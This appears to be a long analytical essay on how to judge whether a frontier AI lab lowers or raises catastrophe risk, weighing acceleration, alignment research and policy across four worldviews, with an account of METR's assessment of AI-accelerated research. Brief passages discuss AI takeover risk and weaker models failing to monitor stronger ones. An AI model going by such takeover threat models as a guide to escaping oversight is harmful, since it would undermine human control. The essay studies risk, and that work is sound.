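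At the same pace, a law that a lab proposed in December 2026 would not bind anyone until March 2031. If the law would then remove one percentage point of risk, and we ignore any change in its chance of passing, an assessor who sees a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives after that date should credit the lab with 0.9 points. An assessor who sees a 30% chance should credit it with 0.3. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, so neither assessor should treat this 51-month delay as a minimum.

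A lab can do harm through policy much faster than it can do good. Drafting a new law takes years, but lobbying can stop a finished bill in the week of the vote. Short timelines therefore reduce the credit a lab gets for new proposals without reducing the blame for defeating a useful bill that was about to pass. Measures that don't need legislation, such as a safety commitment that several companies adopt at once, also count for more when timelines are short.

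Other political work takes even longer to have an effect. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state office, who may later move to more influential posts. This support is worth more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. The same is true of outreach to students and building a strong AI safety field in China. On short timelines, writing detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques is more useful.

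Long timelines can also weaken a lab's influence. People who worry about AI risk currently have close ties to the leading American companies, and many work for them. By 2045, governments might run the main AI projects, other companies might have overtaken today's leaders, or China might be ahead. A law can take full effect on such a timeline, but the lab that wanted it may no longer be influential.

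### Does a lab remove a number of months or a share of the time left?

An assessor comparing the harm from acceleration on short and long timelines has to decide whether a lab removes a fixed amount of time or a fixed share of it. A lab might bring transformative AI forward by three months whether it was twenty years away or two. Or it might shorten the remaining time by 5%, which would be 12 months out of twenty years and 1.2 months out of two.

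The table below uses invented values, with a month on the short timeline worth ten times as much as a month on the long one.

| | 20 years left | 2 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a month | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Harm if the lab removes 3 months | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| Months lost if the lab removes 5% of the time | 12 | 1.2 |
| Harm if the lab removes 5% of the time | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

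Acceleration that removes a fixed number of months does a tenth as much harm on the long timeline as on the short one, while acceleration that removes a fixed share of the timeline does the same harm on both. The common claim that acceleration does little harm on long timelines therefore depends on assuming that a lab removes a fixed number of months. If late months are worth only five times as much as early ones, which is the low end of Larsen and colleagues' guess, removing a fixed share does twice as much harm on the long timeline as on the short one.

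Even the equal result is generous to long timelines, because it treats all 12 lost months as early ones. A speed-up that continues to the end also shortens the last two years by 5%. In that case 1.2 of the 12 months are late ones, and at the prices in the table the total harm is

(1.2 × 1) + (10.8 × 0.1) = 2.28 points,

nearly twice the harm on the two-year timeline.

Whether a lab brings AI forward by a fixed number of months or by a fixed share of the remaining time depends on how it speeds AI up. A product launch that alerts investors a few months early has a roughly fixed effect, which is why Christiano and Habryka could measure ChatGPT's effect in weeks when they argued about it. Adding another well-funded company to the race speeds up research for as long as the company keeps competing, so its effect is closer to a fixed share. A 5% cut in the wait for transformative AI, counted from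 Anthropic's founding in 2021, would have brought it forward by about 4 months if it arrives in 2028 and by about 16 months if it arrives in 2046.

A single technical breakthrough is harder to classify. If progress depends mainly on how good existing AI systems are, because they do the research, a breakthrough worth three months of progress brings every later step forward by three months. If progress depends mainly on data centres and chip factories that take a set time to build, the breakthrough saves less time as the pace increases, because three months of progress at today's pace would take only six weeks once the pace had doubled.

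An assessor can estimate the effect of past launches in months and the lab's continuing effect on competition as a share, instead of using one measure for everything.

### Forethought's comparison of short and long timelines

Transformative AI might arrive in two years or in twenty, and people who want to reduce the risk have to decide which case to prepare for. Some argue for focusing on short timelines because the danger would be greater and fewer people would be ready for it. Forethought examined this argument by comparing scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It compared the "leverage" of work in each scenario, meaning how much good a strategy would do if that scenario came true, regardless of how likely the scenario is.

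Several considerations do favour focusing on short timelines. AI would probably improve more suddenly in that case, so trusted weaker models would be less able to monitor stronger ones. That raises the risk of an AI takeover, so there is more risk to reduce. On longer timelines, governments and philanthropists would have time to notice the problem and might solve much of it without anyone else's help.

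Longer timelines, by contrast, allow people to accumulate money, researchers and knowledge. By the end of 2027 the AI safety community would be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but it probably couldn't spend most of that money well so quickly. A slower transition might let it spend the money on large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can control. Contrary to the usual view, though, longer timelines might also increase the risk. Today's models learn from human writing and understand human values fairly well, and whatever replaces them might be less safe.

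Forethought then added a factor that it thought others had neglected:

impact on takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a small group of people would seize power instead. Two contributors, identified as Mia and Will, each estimated the chance that a world without an AI takeover would reach a nearly ideal future. To get there, it would have to avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, give influence to people with good enough values, and avoid serious mistakes in working out what those values imply.

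| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The main worry about 2027 was that a sudden takeoff would concentrate power in a few hands, while the main worry about 2045 was the growing influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. Both contributors therefore rated 2035 highest. Mia rated it 29% above 2027, and Will rated it 54% above. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as removing about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

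Mia's 2045 figure seems to be wrong. Her four probabilities for that year are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to 0.157. Using 0.157 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order.

Forethought concluded that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years. Within that range, leverage is highest near the short end for researchers and policy experts who can start at once, and near the long end for funders. Work on improving a future without a takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is more than ten years from full automation. The two contributors held these views loosely and said they could easily have put short timelines first if they had made the estimates on another day.

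The conclusion doesn't apply directly to a verdict in percentage points of catastrophe risk, because that unit counts every future without a catastrophe as equally good. Leaving out the value of the future removes the advantage of 2035, so short timelines look better for direct work than they do in the note. A lab's alignment researchers can start at once, which suggests giving their work a high weight if transformative AI is near. The money that the lab's employees and investors might give away would matter more on a longer timeline.

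The range also needs updating because Forethought published the note in January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. The end of 2027 is now about one year away, so even some direct work may no longer have time to produce results in that scenario.

### Buying time instead of doing research

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez drew a different conclusion from their belief in fairly short timelines. They thought about 20% of alignment researchers were working on buying time and that 40–60% should be. This work would include explaining the risks to the leaders of AI labs, demonstrating theoretical dangers in real models, and building tests that might persuade a lab to delay a dangerous system. They singled out a team under Beth Barnes that designed such tests and later became the evaluation organisation METR. They roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time gave the field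 1.5 to 5 hours of research.

By the earlier rule of thumb, buying time beats ordinary research when m × p > n, where m is the months gained, p the number of researchers and n one person's own months of research. If n is all the time left, dividing both sides by n × p gives

m/n > 1/p.

With 300 researchers, one person has to delay transformative AI by more than a 300th of the time left to do better than they would by joining the research. That is 2.4 days if AI is two years away, or 24 days if it is twenty years away. A campaign that delays AI by a week would be better than research on the two-year timeline and worse on the twenty-year one. But if the campaign delays AI by a fixed share of the time left, the length of the timeline doesn't affect the comparison.

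One commenter in the online discussion compared the roughly 300 people in alignment research with perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI, and concluded that one person's effort to slow AI should on average be about 100 times less effective than one person's alignment research. By this reasoning, someone would need to be exceptionally good at buying time to make up the difference. Another commenter objected that the rule of thumb doesn't include the 30,000 at all.

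The objection is right about how much delay a person needs to cause, but the number of people advancing AI, about 30,000, still affects how hard that is. If the pace of AI is proportional to their number, slowing it by a 300th means offsetting the work of 100 of them. If the pace rises only with the square root of their number, it means offsetting about 200. Declining a job at an AI lab can't achieve that, though persuading several labs to adopt a safety standard might. The figures are several years old, and counting people now misses the work that AI systems do.

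The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a lab that speeds AI up. Suppose a lab makes AI progress 3% faster until transformative AI arrives, and has also contributed 300 researcher-years of alignment work to a field that stays at 1,000 people.

- With two years left, the field loses 58 researcher-years and the lab has given it 300.
- With twenty years left, the field loses 583 researcher-years and the lab has still given it only 300.

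In this example, the lab helps on a short timeline and does harm on a long one, the opposite of the usual rule. The result changes if the lab keeps doing research. A lab that permanently adds 10% to the alignment workforce and 3% to the pace of AI leaves the field with about 7% more research on either timeline. A single early contribution might also be worth more than the hours of work it adds if much of the later research builds on it.

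Habryka replied to Larsen and colleagues that many attempts to buy time make timelines shorter, because people who hear how powerful AI will be want to help build it so that they have a say in how others use it. He also thought that talented people who joined AI labs to gain influence had mainly sped up AI, with very limited success in making the labs safer. He considered buying time one of the best things he could do himself, but he was terrified of a movement of 10,000 people attempting it.

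Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the careful labs might let a less careful one win. In 2022, he and his two co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. This objection, and the objection that a warning might prompt someone to found a rival lab, both matter more on long timelines, because a new lab or a careless competitor that starts far behind needs years to catch up.

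### The pace of progress in late 2026

Several findings from October and November 2026 bear on how much time is left. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

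The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

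METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research explains about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can check only part of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

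Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets the threshold at two years of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects. Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before it told investors, Anthropic had said, though without certainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

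The threshold may have been close for months. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

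By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the lab's AI progress. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used different measures, so the gap between their results may be smaller than it looks.

Many people shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If transformative AI were six years away at the old pace, it would be 4.6 years away at METR's low speed-up figure of 1.3 times, three at the central figure of 2, and two at the high figure of 3, assuming the whole industry kept to that pace. Continued acceleration would shorten these times further.

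Faster AI development affects the channels unequally. If AI also doubles the speed of alignment research, researchers can do as much in three years as they previously could in six. But faster AI development doesn't make legislatures twice as fast, so a law that takes 51 months would meet a six-year deadline and miss a three-year one.

### Why a lab's pace is not its effect on the world's timeline

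METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its figure does not show that Anthropic has halved the time left before transformative AI. Estimating the acceleration channel requires comparing the world as it is with a world without Anthropic.

Even inside one company, a large speed-up in one kind of work can become a small one overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has several steps:

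1. Capabilities depend on better methods and on more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the required increase in labour is perhaps tenfold.

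Anthropic's staff informally estimate the increase at about twelvefold. On these estimates, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the company's progress, and the effect on the rest of the world can be even smaller.

Transformative AI arrives when the first lab builds it. Suppose Anthropic has doubled its speed and is now on course to build it in 24 months instead of 48, while its closest rival is on course for 27. The doubling has brought transformative AI forward by only three months, because the rival would otherwise have built it in 27. If the rival were on course for 20 months, Anthropic's doubling wouldn't change the date at all through this route.

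How much a lab accelerates AI development depends on its effect on rivals as well as its own pace. If Anthropic didn't exist, some of its researchers and investors would have gone to the rival, which might then have needed 26 months instead of 27. That would lower Anthropic's acceleration from three months to two. But competition from Anthropic may have pushed the rival to spend more and take less care. If the rival would have taken 30 months without that pressure, the acceleration is six months.

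Techniques can spread too. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is true, a leak or a departing employee could pass part of the company's speed-up to other developers, and the effect on the world's timeline would be larger than the company's lead suggests. Secrecy limits this effect, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how fast the company is moving.

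Anthropic's account of its competition suggests that its lead is small. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build its own successors. If its rivals are that close, removing Anthropic from the race today might delay transformative AI by only a few months. The filing can't show how much Anthropic's earlier success helped those rivals get so close.

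## One set of estimates judged under four worldviews

Nobody has measured by how many months a real lab has shortened AI timelines. This section therefore uses an invented lab, holds its assumed effects fixed, and changes only the beliefs about alignment and timelines. The numbers in the ledger below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not evidence about Anthropic or any other company.

Four assessors agree about what the lab has done. Compared with a world without it, the lab:

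- brings transformative AI forward by 3 months
- adds 5% to the world's alignment research
- raises the chance that governments adopt binding safety rules by 2 percentage points.

The four worldviews differ on whether alignment is easy or hard and whether timelines are long or short. Each has its own weights, in percentage points of risk.

| Stipulated weight | Easy, long | Easy, short | Hard, long | Hard, short |
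|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added by each lost month | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Risk removed by each 1% of extra research | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Risk removed by the rules if governments adopt them | 1 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

Losing a month does the most harm when alignment is hard and timelines are short, because the danger is great and there is little time to prepare. Research is most valuable when alignment is hard and timelines are long, because developers then have time to adopt the results. Rules achieve little if alignment is easy. In the ledger, rules take effect in time even on a short timeline, which is a generous assumption given how slowly legislatures work.

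Multiplying each estimate by its weight gives the lab's effect through each channel. The rules count at 2% of their full value because the lab raises the chance of their being adopted by only 2 percentage points.

| Effect on risk, in points | Easy, long | Easy, short | Hard, long | Hard, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by acceleration | 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 | 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.40 |
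| Removed by research | 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 | 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 |
| Removed by policy | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 | 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 |
| Net reduction in risk | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.15 | −1.80 |

The bottom row is research plus policy minus acceleration. A positive number means the lab makes the world safer, which is the reverse of the sign convention for V in the original formula. Three assessors approve of the lab, by 0.09 to 0.15 points. The fourth disapproves by 1.80 points, twelve times the largest margin of approval.

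The usual rule works well in the two extreme cases. If alignment is easy and timelines are long, research outweighs the other two channels together. If alignment is hard and timelines are short, acceleration outweighs research and policy together by four to one. The rule gave conflicting answers for someone who expects hard alignment and long timelines, and in this case the totals are close. Acceleration is the largest single effect, adding 0.45 points, but research and policy together remove 0.60. If each lost month added 0.2 points instead of 0.15, the lab's benefits and harms would cancel out.

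### Break-even acceleration

The break-even acceleration is the number of months at which a lab's benefits and costs cancel. To find it, an assessor divides the risk that research and policy remove by the price of a month:

- Easy, long: (0.15 + 0.02) ÷ 0.02 = 8.5 months
- Easy, short: (0.20 + 0.04) ÷ 0.05 = 4.8 months
- Hard, long: (0.30 + 0.30) ÷ 0.15 = 4 months
- Hard, short: (0.20 + 0.40) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 months.

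All four assessors would approve of the lab if it had sped AI up by less than about three weeks, and all would condemn it if the speedup were more than eight and a half months. They disagree only about speedups between those figures, and the stipulated 3 months is well inside that range.

Halving every weight in the hard-short column would halve the damage, to 0.90 points, but leave the break-even at 0.75 months, because harm and benefit are both proportional to the level of risk.

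### The same ledger in months

Dividing each entry by the price of a month in its own column converts the ledger into months.

| Effect, in equivalent months | Easy, long | Easy, short | Hard, long | Hard, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to acceleration | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gained from research | 7.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Gained from policy | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Net gain | +5.5 | +1.8 | +1 | −2.25 |

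Each assessor reaches the same verdict as before, but the disagreement looks different. In points, the research effect varies only twofold, from 0.15 to 0.30, while the harm from acceleration varies fortyfold, from 0.06 to 2.40. In months, acceleration is always 3 and research ranges from 7.5 down to 0.25. The assessors therefore seem to disagree mainly about the harm from acceleration when the effects are measured in points, but about the value of research when they are measured in months.

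Both ledgers contain the same beliefs. The assessors disagree about the ratio of the research effect to the acceleration effect. That ratio is 2.5 if alignment is easy and timelines are long, and one twelfth if alignment is hard and timelines are short, a thirtyfold range in either unit. Before calling one channel certain and another uncertain, an assessor should check whether the difference comes from the choice of unit.

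### Why the two averages have opposite signs

Suppose a fifth assessor can't choose between the worldviews and gives each a 25% credence, meaning a 25% probability of being true. The average in points is

(0.11 + 0.09 + 0.15 − 1.80) ÷ 4 = −0.36,

so the lab raises the risk. The average in months is

(5.5 + 1.8 + 1 − 2.25) ÷ 4 = +1.5,

so the lab seems to be worth an extra month and a half of preparation.

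The signs differ, as they did for assessors A and B, because a month changes risk by a different amount in each worldview. The gain of 5.5 months in the easy-long column lowers risk by 0.11 points, and the loss of 2.25 months in the hard-short column raises it by 1.80 points. The average in months counts the gain more than twice as heavily as the loss, although the loss changes risk by sixteen times as much.

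A count of catastrophes shows that the average in points is the one to trust. In 40,000 hypothetical worlds, with 10,000 of each kind, the lab prevents 11 catastrophes in the easy-long worlds, 9 in the easy-short worlds and 15 in the hard-long worlds, but causes 180 in the hard-short worlds. That is a net increase of 145 catastrophes, or 0.36 for every hundred worlds, which matches the average in points.

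Averaging in months resembles the mistake in the two-envelope puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one without looking inside. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or half of x, which averages 1.25x, so it seems you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) distinguishes several forms of this argument. In the form closest to the ledger, x is the amount in the envelope you hold, so it is a unit whose size varies. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, switching gains one x when x is $50 and loses half an x when x is $100. The gain and the loss are both $50, so switching gains nothing on average. Ackermans accepts that the ratio between the envelopes averages 1.25 but shows that basing a choice on that average is invalid. The valid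 comparison divides the expected amount in one envelope by the expected amount in the other.

The same correction works for the lab. Its average effect is −0.3625 points before rounding, and the average price of a month is

(0.02 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.255 points.

Dividing the first by the second gives a loss of about 1.4 months, so an assessor who prefers months can average in points and then convert the result.

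A unit can vary without causing trouble. People make sensible choices in dollars without knowing exactly what a dollar will be worth. Ackermans proves that comparisons are safe if the unit has the same expected size in every case the calculation distinguishes. The combined total in the two envelopes meets this condition, because its expected value is the same whether you are holding the larger amount or the smaller. A month in the ledger falls far short of it, because the month's value varies fortyfold between worldviews.

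A unit whose value varies less between worldviews can still give the right sign. If the fifth assessor measures everything in percentage increases in alignment research, the lab is worth +3.7, +2.3, +2.5 and −45 in the four columns, for an average of about −9. That is equivalent to losing about 9% of the world's alignment research. The value of a 1% increase varies only twofold across the columns, which is too little to offset the large loss in the hard-short column.

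### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

Averaging in points works because the worldviews differ about facts, and a catastrophe is the same event in all of them. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* shows why this matters with a choice between creating one happy human and two happy elephants. Suppose we can measure happiness and the human's is 1, while the elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. We should choose the elephants, because their expected value is 1.25. There is no paradox, because we are uncertain only about how happy the elephants are, and the scale is fixed.

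Now suppose we know all the facts about elephants but are torn between two moral theories, one that counts the pair as worth half a human and another that counts them as worth two. Nothing determines how a unit of value in one theory converts into a unit in the other. Multiplying every value in the first theory by 1,000 leaves its advice unchanged but reverses which side has the higher average, so that the human now wins by 500.5 to 251. The essay concludes that no correct average exists in such a case, and favours letting the theories bargain over resources like factions in a parliament.

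*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends averaging even between moral theories, as long as their scales of value are comparable. In *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) doubts that they always are. The grantmaker uses "worldview" more broadly, to cover moral as well as factual beliefs. It thinks some of its worldviews differ on what kind of thing matters at all, and it divides its money between them without converting everything into one unit.

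The lab's ledger avoids this problem only as long as the assessors agree on what they want to prevent. They would no longer agree if some of them adopted Bostrom's calculation, which measures outcomes in years of life for people alive today. An assessor who is unsure whether to count future generations can still average over the four factual worldviews, but should calculate one average that counts those generations and one that doesn't, and report both.

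### How much credence in the worst case is enough

The fifth assessor doesn't need to give hard alignment and short timelines a 25% credence to condemn the lab. Let p be the credence in that worldview, and divide the rest equally between the other three. The average benefit in those three is (0.11 + 0.09 + 0.15) ÷ 3 = 0.117 points. The total is zero when

1.80 × p = 0.117 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 0.061. A credence of just over 6% is enough to turn the total negative. Dividing the rest unequally makes little difference. The threshold is 4.8% if all of it goes to the easy-short worldview and 7.7% if it all goes to the hard-long one.

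Someone who shares Christiano's one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year would pass the low bar of 6% by thinking there was an 18% chance that alignment is hard in that case. An assessor who averaged in months, which is the wrong unit, would need a 55% credence to reach the same verdict, so the lab would look safe to almost everyone who wasn't already convinced of the worst case.

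The threshold depends heavily on how much the lab accelerates AI.

| Acceleration | Credence in hard alignment and short timelines that turns the total negative |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 57% |
| 2 months | 16% |
| 3 months | 6% |
| 4 months | 1.6% |

If the acceleration is more than about 4.6 months, the total is negative even at zero credence, because the average verdict on the lab under the other three worldviews is then negative.

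### When better estimates settle the matter

The four assessors started with the same estimates, so only their weights could divide them. It would be wrong to conclude that estimates don't matter. Suppose new evidence shows that the lab brought transformative AI forward by half a month instead of three months. With research and policy unchanged, the ledger becomes:

- Easy, long: 0.17 − (0.5 × 0.02) = +0.16 points
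- Easy, short: 0.24 − (0.5 × 0.05) = +0.22 points
- Hard, long: 0.60 − (0.5 × 0.15) = +0.53 points
- Hard, short: 0.60 − (0.5 × 0.8) = +0.20 points.

The holders of all four worldviews now approve of the lab, though none of them has changed their mind about alignment or timelines. An investigation that could establish that the acceleration was under three weeks would be more useful than another argument about how hard alignment is.

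Evidence about policy matters most to the assessor who expects hard alignment and long timelines. If the lab turned out to have lobbied against the rules, lowering their chance of adoption by 2 points instead of raising it, this assessor's verdict would fall from +0.15 to −0.45. The two assessors who think alignment is easy would still approve, though the one who expects short timelines would do so by only 0.01 points. The fourth would condemn the lab more strongly than before. The assessors would then be split two against two, instead of three to one in the lab's favor.

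Some of the weights may also be inconsistent with each other. If transformative AI is two years away, losing a month removes about 4% of the remaining research time. In the easy-short column, each 1% of research is worth 0.04 points, so the lost research alone should add about 0.17 points of risk, but the weight for a lost month in that column is only 0.05. An assessor could defend the lower figure by arguing that each month of waiting carries about 0.12 points of risk of its own, which losing a month avoids, or by taking "short" to mean almost seven years. Otherwise the weight should be at least 0.17, and the lab's effect in that column changes from +0.09 to −0.26.

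In the hard-short column, lost research explains only 0.17 of the 0.8 points. The other 0.63 must come from better security, public warning, new laws and the like, or from months that are unusually productive because they come late. An assessor who doubts that people would use the time in these ways should use a lower figure, and at 0.2 points a month the lab would break even.

Some published judgements imply that a month is worth much more. In Gan's model, which draws on an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a month at the start of takeoff is worth about 2.9 points. At that value, the hard-short break-even is six days, and a 1.4% credence in that worldview is enough to condemn the lab. However, a lab that sped AI up before takeoff would have done less damage per month.

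### If there is no technical solution

In all four columns, research can reduce the risk at least a little. In a fifth case, nobody can ever align superintelligence, and building it always ends in catastrophe. Neither extra research nor a lost month then changes the risk, unless the month would have helped people win a permanent halt. Otherwise, the verdict depends only on the lab's effect on policy.

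Suppose the binding rules would lead to a permanent halt with 40% probability, and that there would be no halt without them. Adopting them removes 40 points of risk, so the lab's 2-point contribution removes 0.8 points. But rules could also make a halt less likely, for instance by licensing frontier development and persuading the public that it is under control. If some halt was possible anyway and the rules lower its chance by 10 points, the lab adds 0.2 points of risk by promoting them. The verdict depends only on whether the rules would make a halt more or less likely, which an assessor can't infer from the lab's support for safety rules.

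With equal credence in all five cases, the average is −0.13 points if the rules lead towards a halt and −0.33 if they lead away from one. The average can't be calculated in months, because a month of acceleration has an effect of zero points in the fifth case, so no number of months equals the policy effect and there is no break-even acceleration. This is true even if the fifth case gets only 1% credence.

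Speeding up AI development by a month can also lower the risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is likely but not certain. In Gan's model, when safety research achieves nothing, fixing the shares of computing power so that takeoff ends a year late adds 5.4 points of risk, or 0.45 points per month of delay. An assessor who expected slower development to take that form would count acceleration as a benefit.

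### What to report

The fifth assessor can publish an expected value, a verdict for each worldview or a break-even figure.

Someone deciding whether the lab does more harm than good needs the expected value of −0.36 points, but that figure hides the disagreement. Four assessors who each thought the lab added 0.36 points of risk would produce the same average as these four. People also tend to repeat a single number without its qualifications. The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, and offered its risk estimates of 75% and 40% "for the sake of example". Quoting only the 8.3% a month that Gan derived from those estimates leaves out both caveats.

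Separate verdicts keep the disagreement visible, but readers may treat them as votes. If three worldviews favor the lab and one condemns it, the lab appears to have majority support, even though the one outweighs the other three. The count also depends on how the assessor divides the worldviews. Splitting short timelines into "one year" and "three years" would add another worldview with hard alignment, which would probably also condemn the lab, without changing what the assessor believes.

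A break-even figure suits readers who have their own view of how much the lab accelerates AI. Government economists call this figure a "switching value". *Switching value*, an entry in the construction industry wiki Designing Buildings, quotes UK Treasury guidance that defines it as the value an input would need to take for a recommended project to stop being worthwhile. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has chapters on switching values and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how a result changes when its inputs do.

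An assessor can calculate a switching value for every estimate, holding the others fixed.

| Estimate | Stipulated value | Value at which the hard-short verdict changes | Value at which the equal-credence average changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 3 months | 0.75 months | 1.6 months |
| Extra alignment research | 5% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Higher chance of binding rules | 2 points | 11 points | 5.8 points |

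By these figures, defending the lab to someone convinced that alignment is hard and timelines are short would require showing that it produces ten times as much research as estimated, has more than five times as much policy influence, or causes only a quarter of the acceleration. For someone undecided between the worldviews, it would be enough to show that the lab causes only a little over half the estimated acceleration.

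The 1.6 months in the last column is the average benefit divided by the average harm per month of acceleration, 0.4025 ÷ 0.255. Averaging the four break-evens gives 4.5 months, which would wrongly suggest that a lab with 3 months of acceleration passes easily. This is the two-envelopes mistake again. An assessor should publish a separate break-even for each worldview or calculate the combined one from points.

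Like a break-even acceleration, Gan's thresholds for how productive safety research must be for a regulator to keep its promises on risk and delay can be used by people who disagree strongly about the level of risk. The thresholds stay the same when the starting risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, provided that the permitted hazard falls in proportion.

The most useful thing to report in a published assessment of a lab is the full set of weights, with a break-even for each worldview. Readers can then work out the expected value using their own credences. An assessor who recommends a decision should also state the expected value in points and the credences behind it, because readers can't tell from separate verdicts what the assessor would do.

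### Whether one high-stakes worldview should decide

At equal credence, the hard-short column determines the result almost alone. The simplest defence of this is that the lab changes whether a catastrophe happens in far more hard-short worlds than in all the others combined, so those worlds should have more influence. Forethought makes a related point about choosing which timeline to prepare for. The good an action does in a scenario has to be weighed against the scenario's probability, and a large enough difference in probability can outweigh a difference in stakes. At a 1% credence, for example, the hard-short column would contribute −0.018 points and the others +0.116, so the lab would pass despite the higher stakes in hard-short worlds.

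Coefficient Giving, which mostly argues for spreading money across worldviews, offers another argument for basing the verdict on the stakes. An investor who bets everything on one stock may go bankrupt, but a philanthropist faces no equivalent danger, so someone who wants to help others as much as possible should accept a high risk of being wrong for a higher expected benefit. By the same reasoning, an assessor should be willing to condemn a lab that is probably harmless or mildly useful if it does enough damage in the remaining cases.

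The main objection is that the verdict then depends on the numbers people know least about. Nobody can reliably tell a 4% credence from an 8% one, yet the verdict on the lab changes at 6%. A more extreme worldview is also easy to invent. If each lost month added 8 percentage points of risk instead of 0.8, a credence of half a percent in that worldview would be enough to turn the verdict against the lab.

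Measuring risk as a probability limits how much an unlikely worldview can affect the verdict. However pessimistic a worldview is, the lab can't add more than 100 percentage points of risk under it. Since the other three worldviews average +0.117 points, a catastrophic worldview needs a credence of at least 0.12% to reverse the verdict. With a unit that has no upper limit, such as the number of future lives lost, a far less likely worldview could reverse it.

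Another objection is that high stakes can also favour the lab. The hard-short column assumes that the lab never uses its position at the frontier to slow anyone down. A one-month industry-wide pause at the start of takeoff is worth about 2.9 points in Gan's model. If the lab had a 50% chance of securing one in the hard-short world, the equal-credence average would rise to zero. There are good reasons to think a racing lab wouldn't do this, but an assessor who includes an extreme harm from the lab should look just as hard for an extreme benefit.

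Some decision rules give the worst case even more weight. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a forum post about how to divide money between causes, shows that the best split depends on what the donor is trying to optimise. A donor who follows a minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, spreads money across worldviews. The same rule leads to a much harsher verdict on a lab, because the decision to found one can't be split like a budget. If the hard-short world is the most dangerous one, the lab makes the worst case worse, and a minimax assessor condemns it at any credence in that world above zero.

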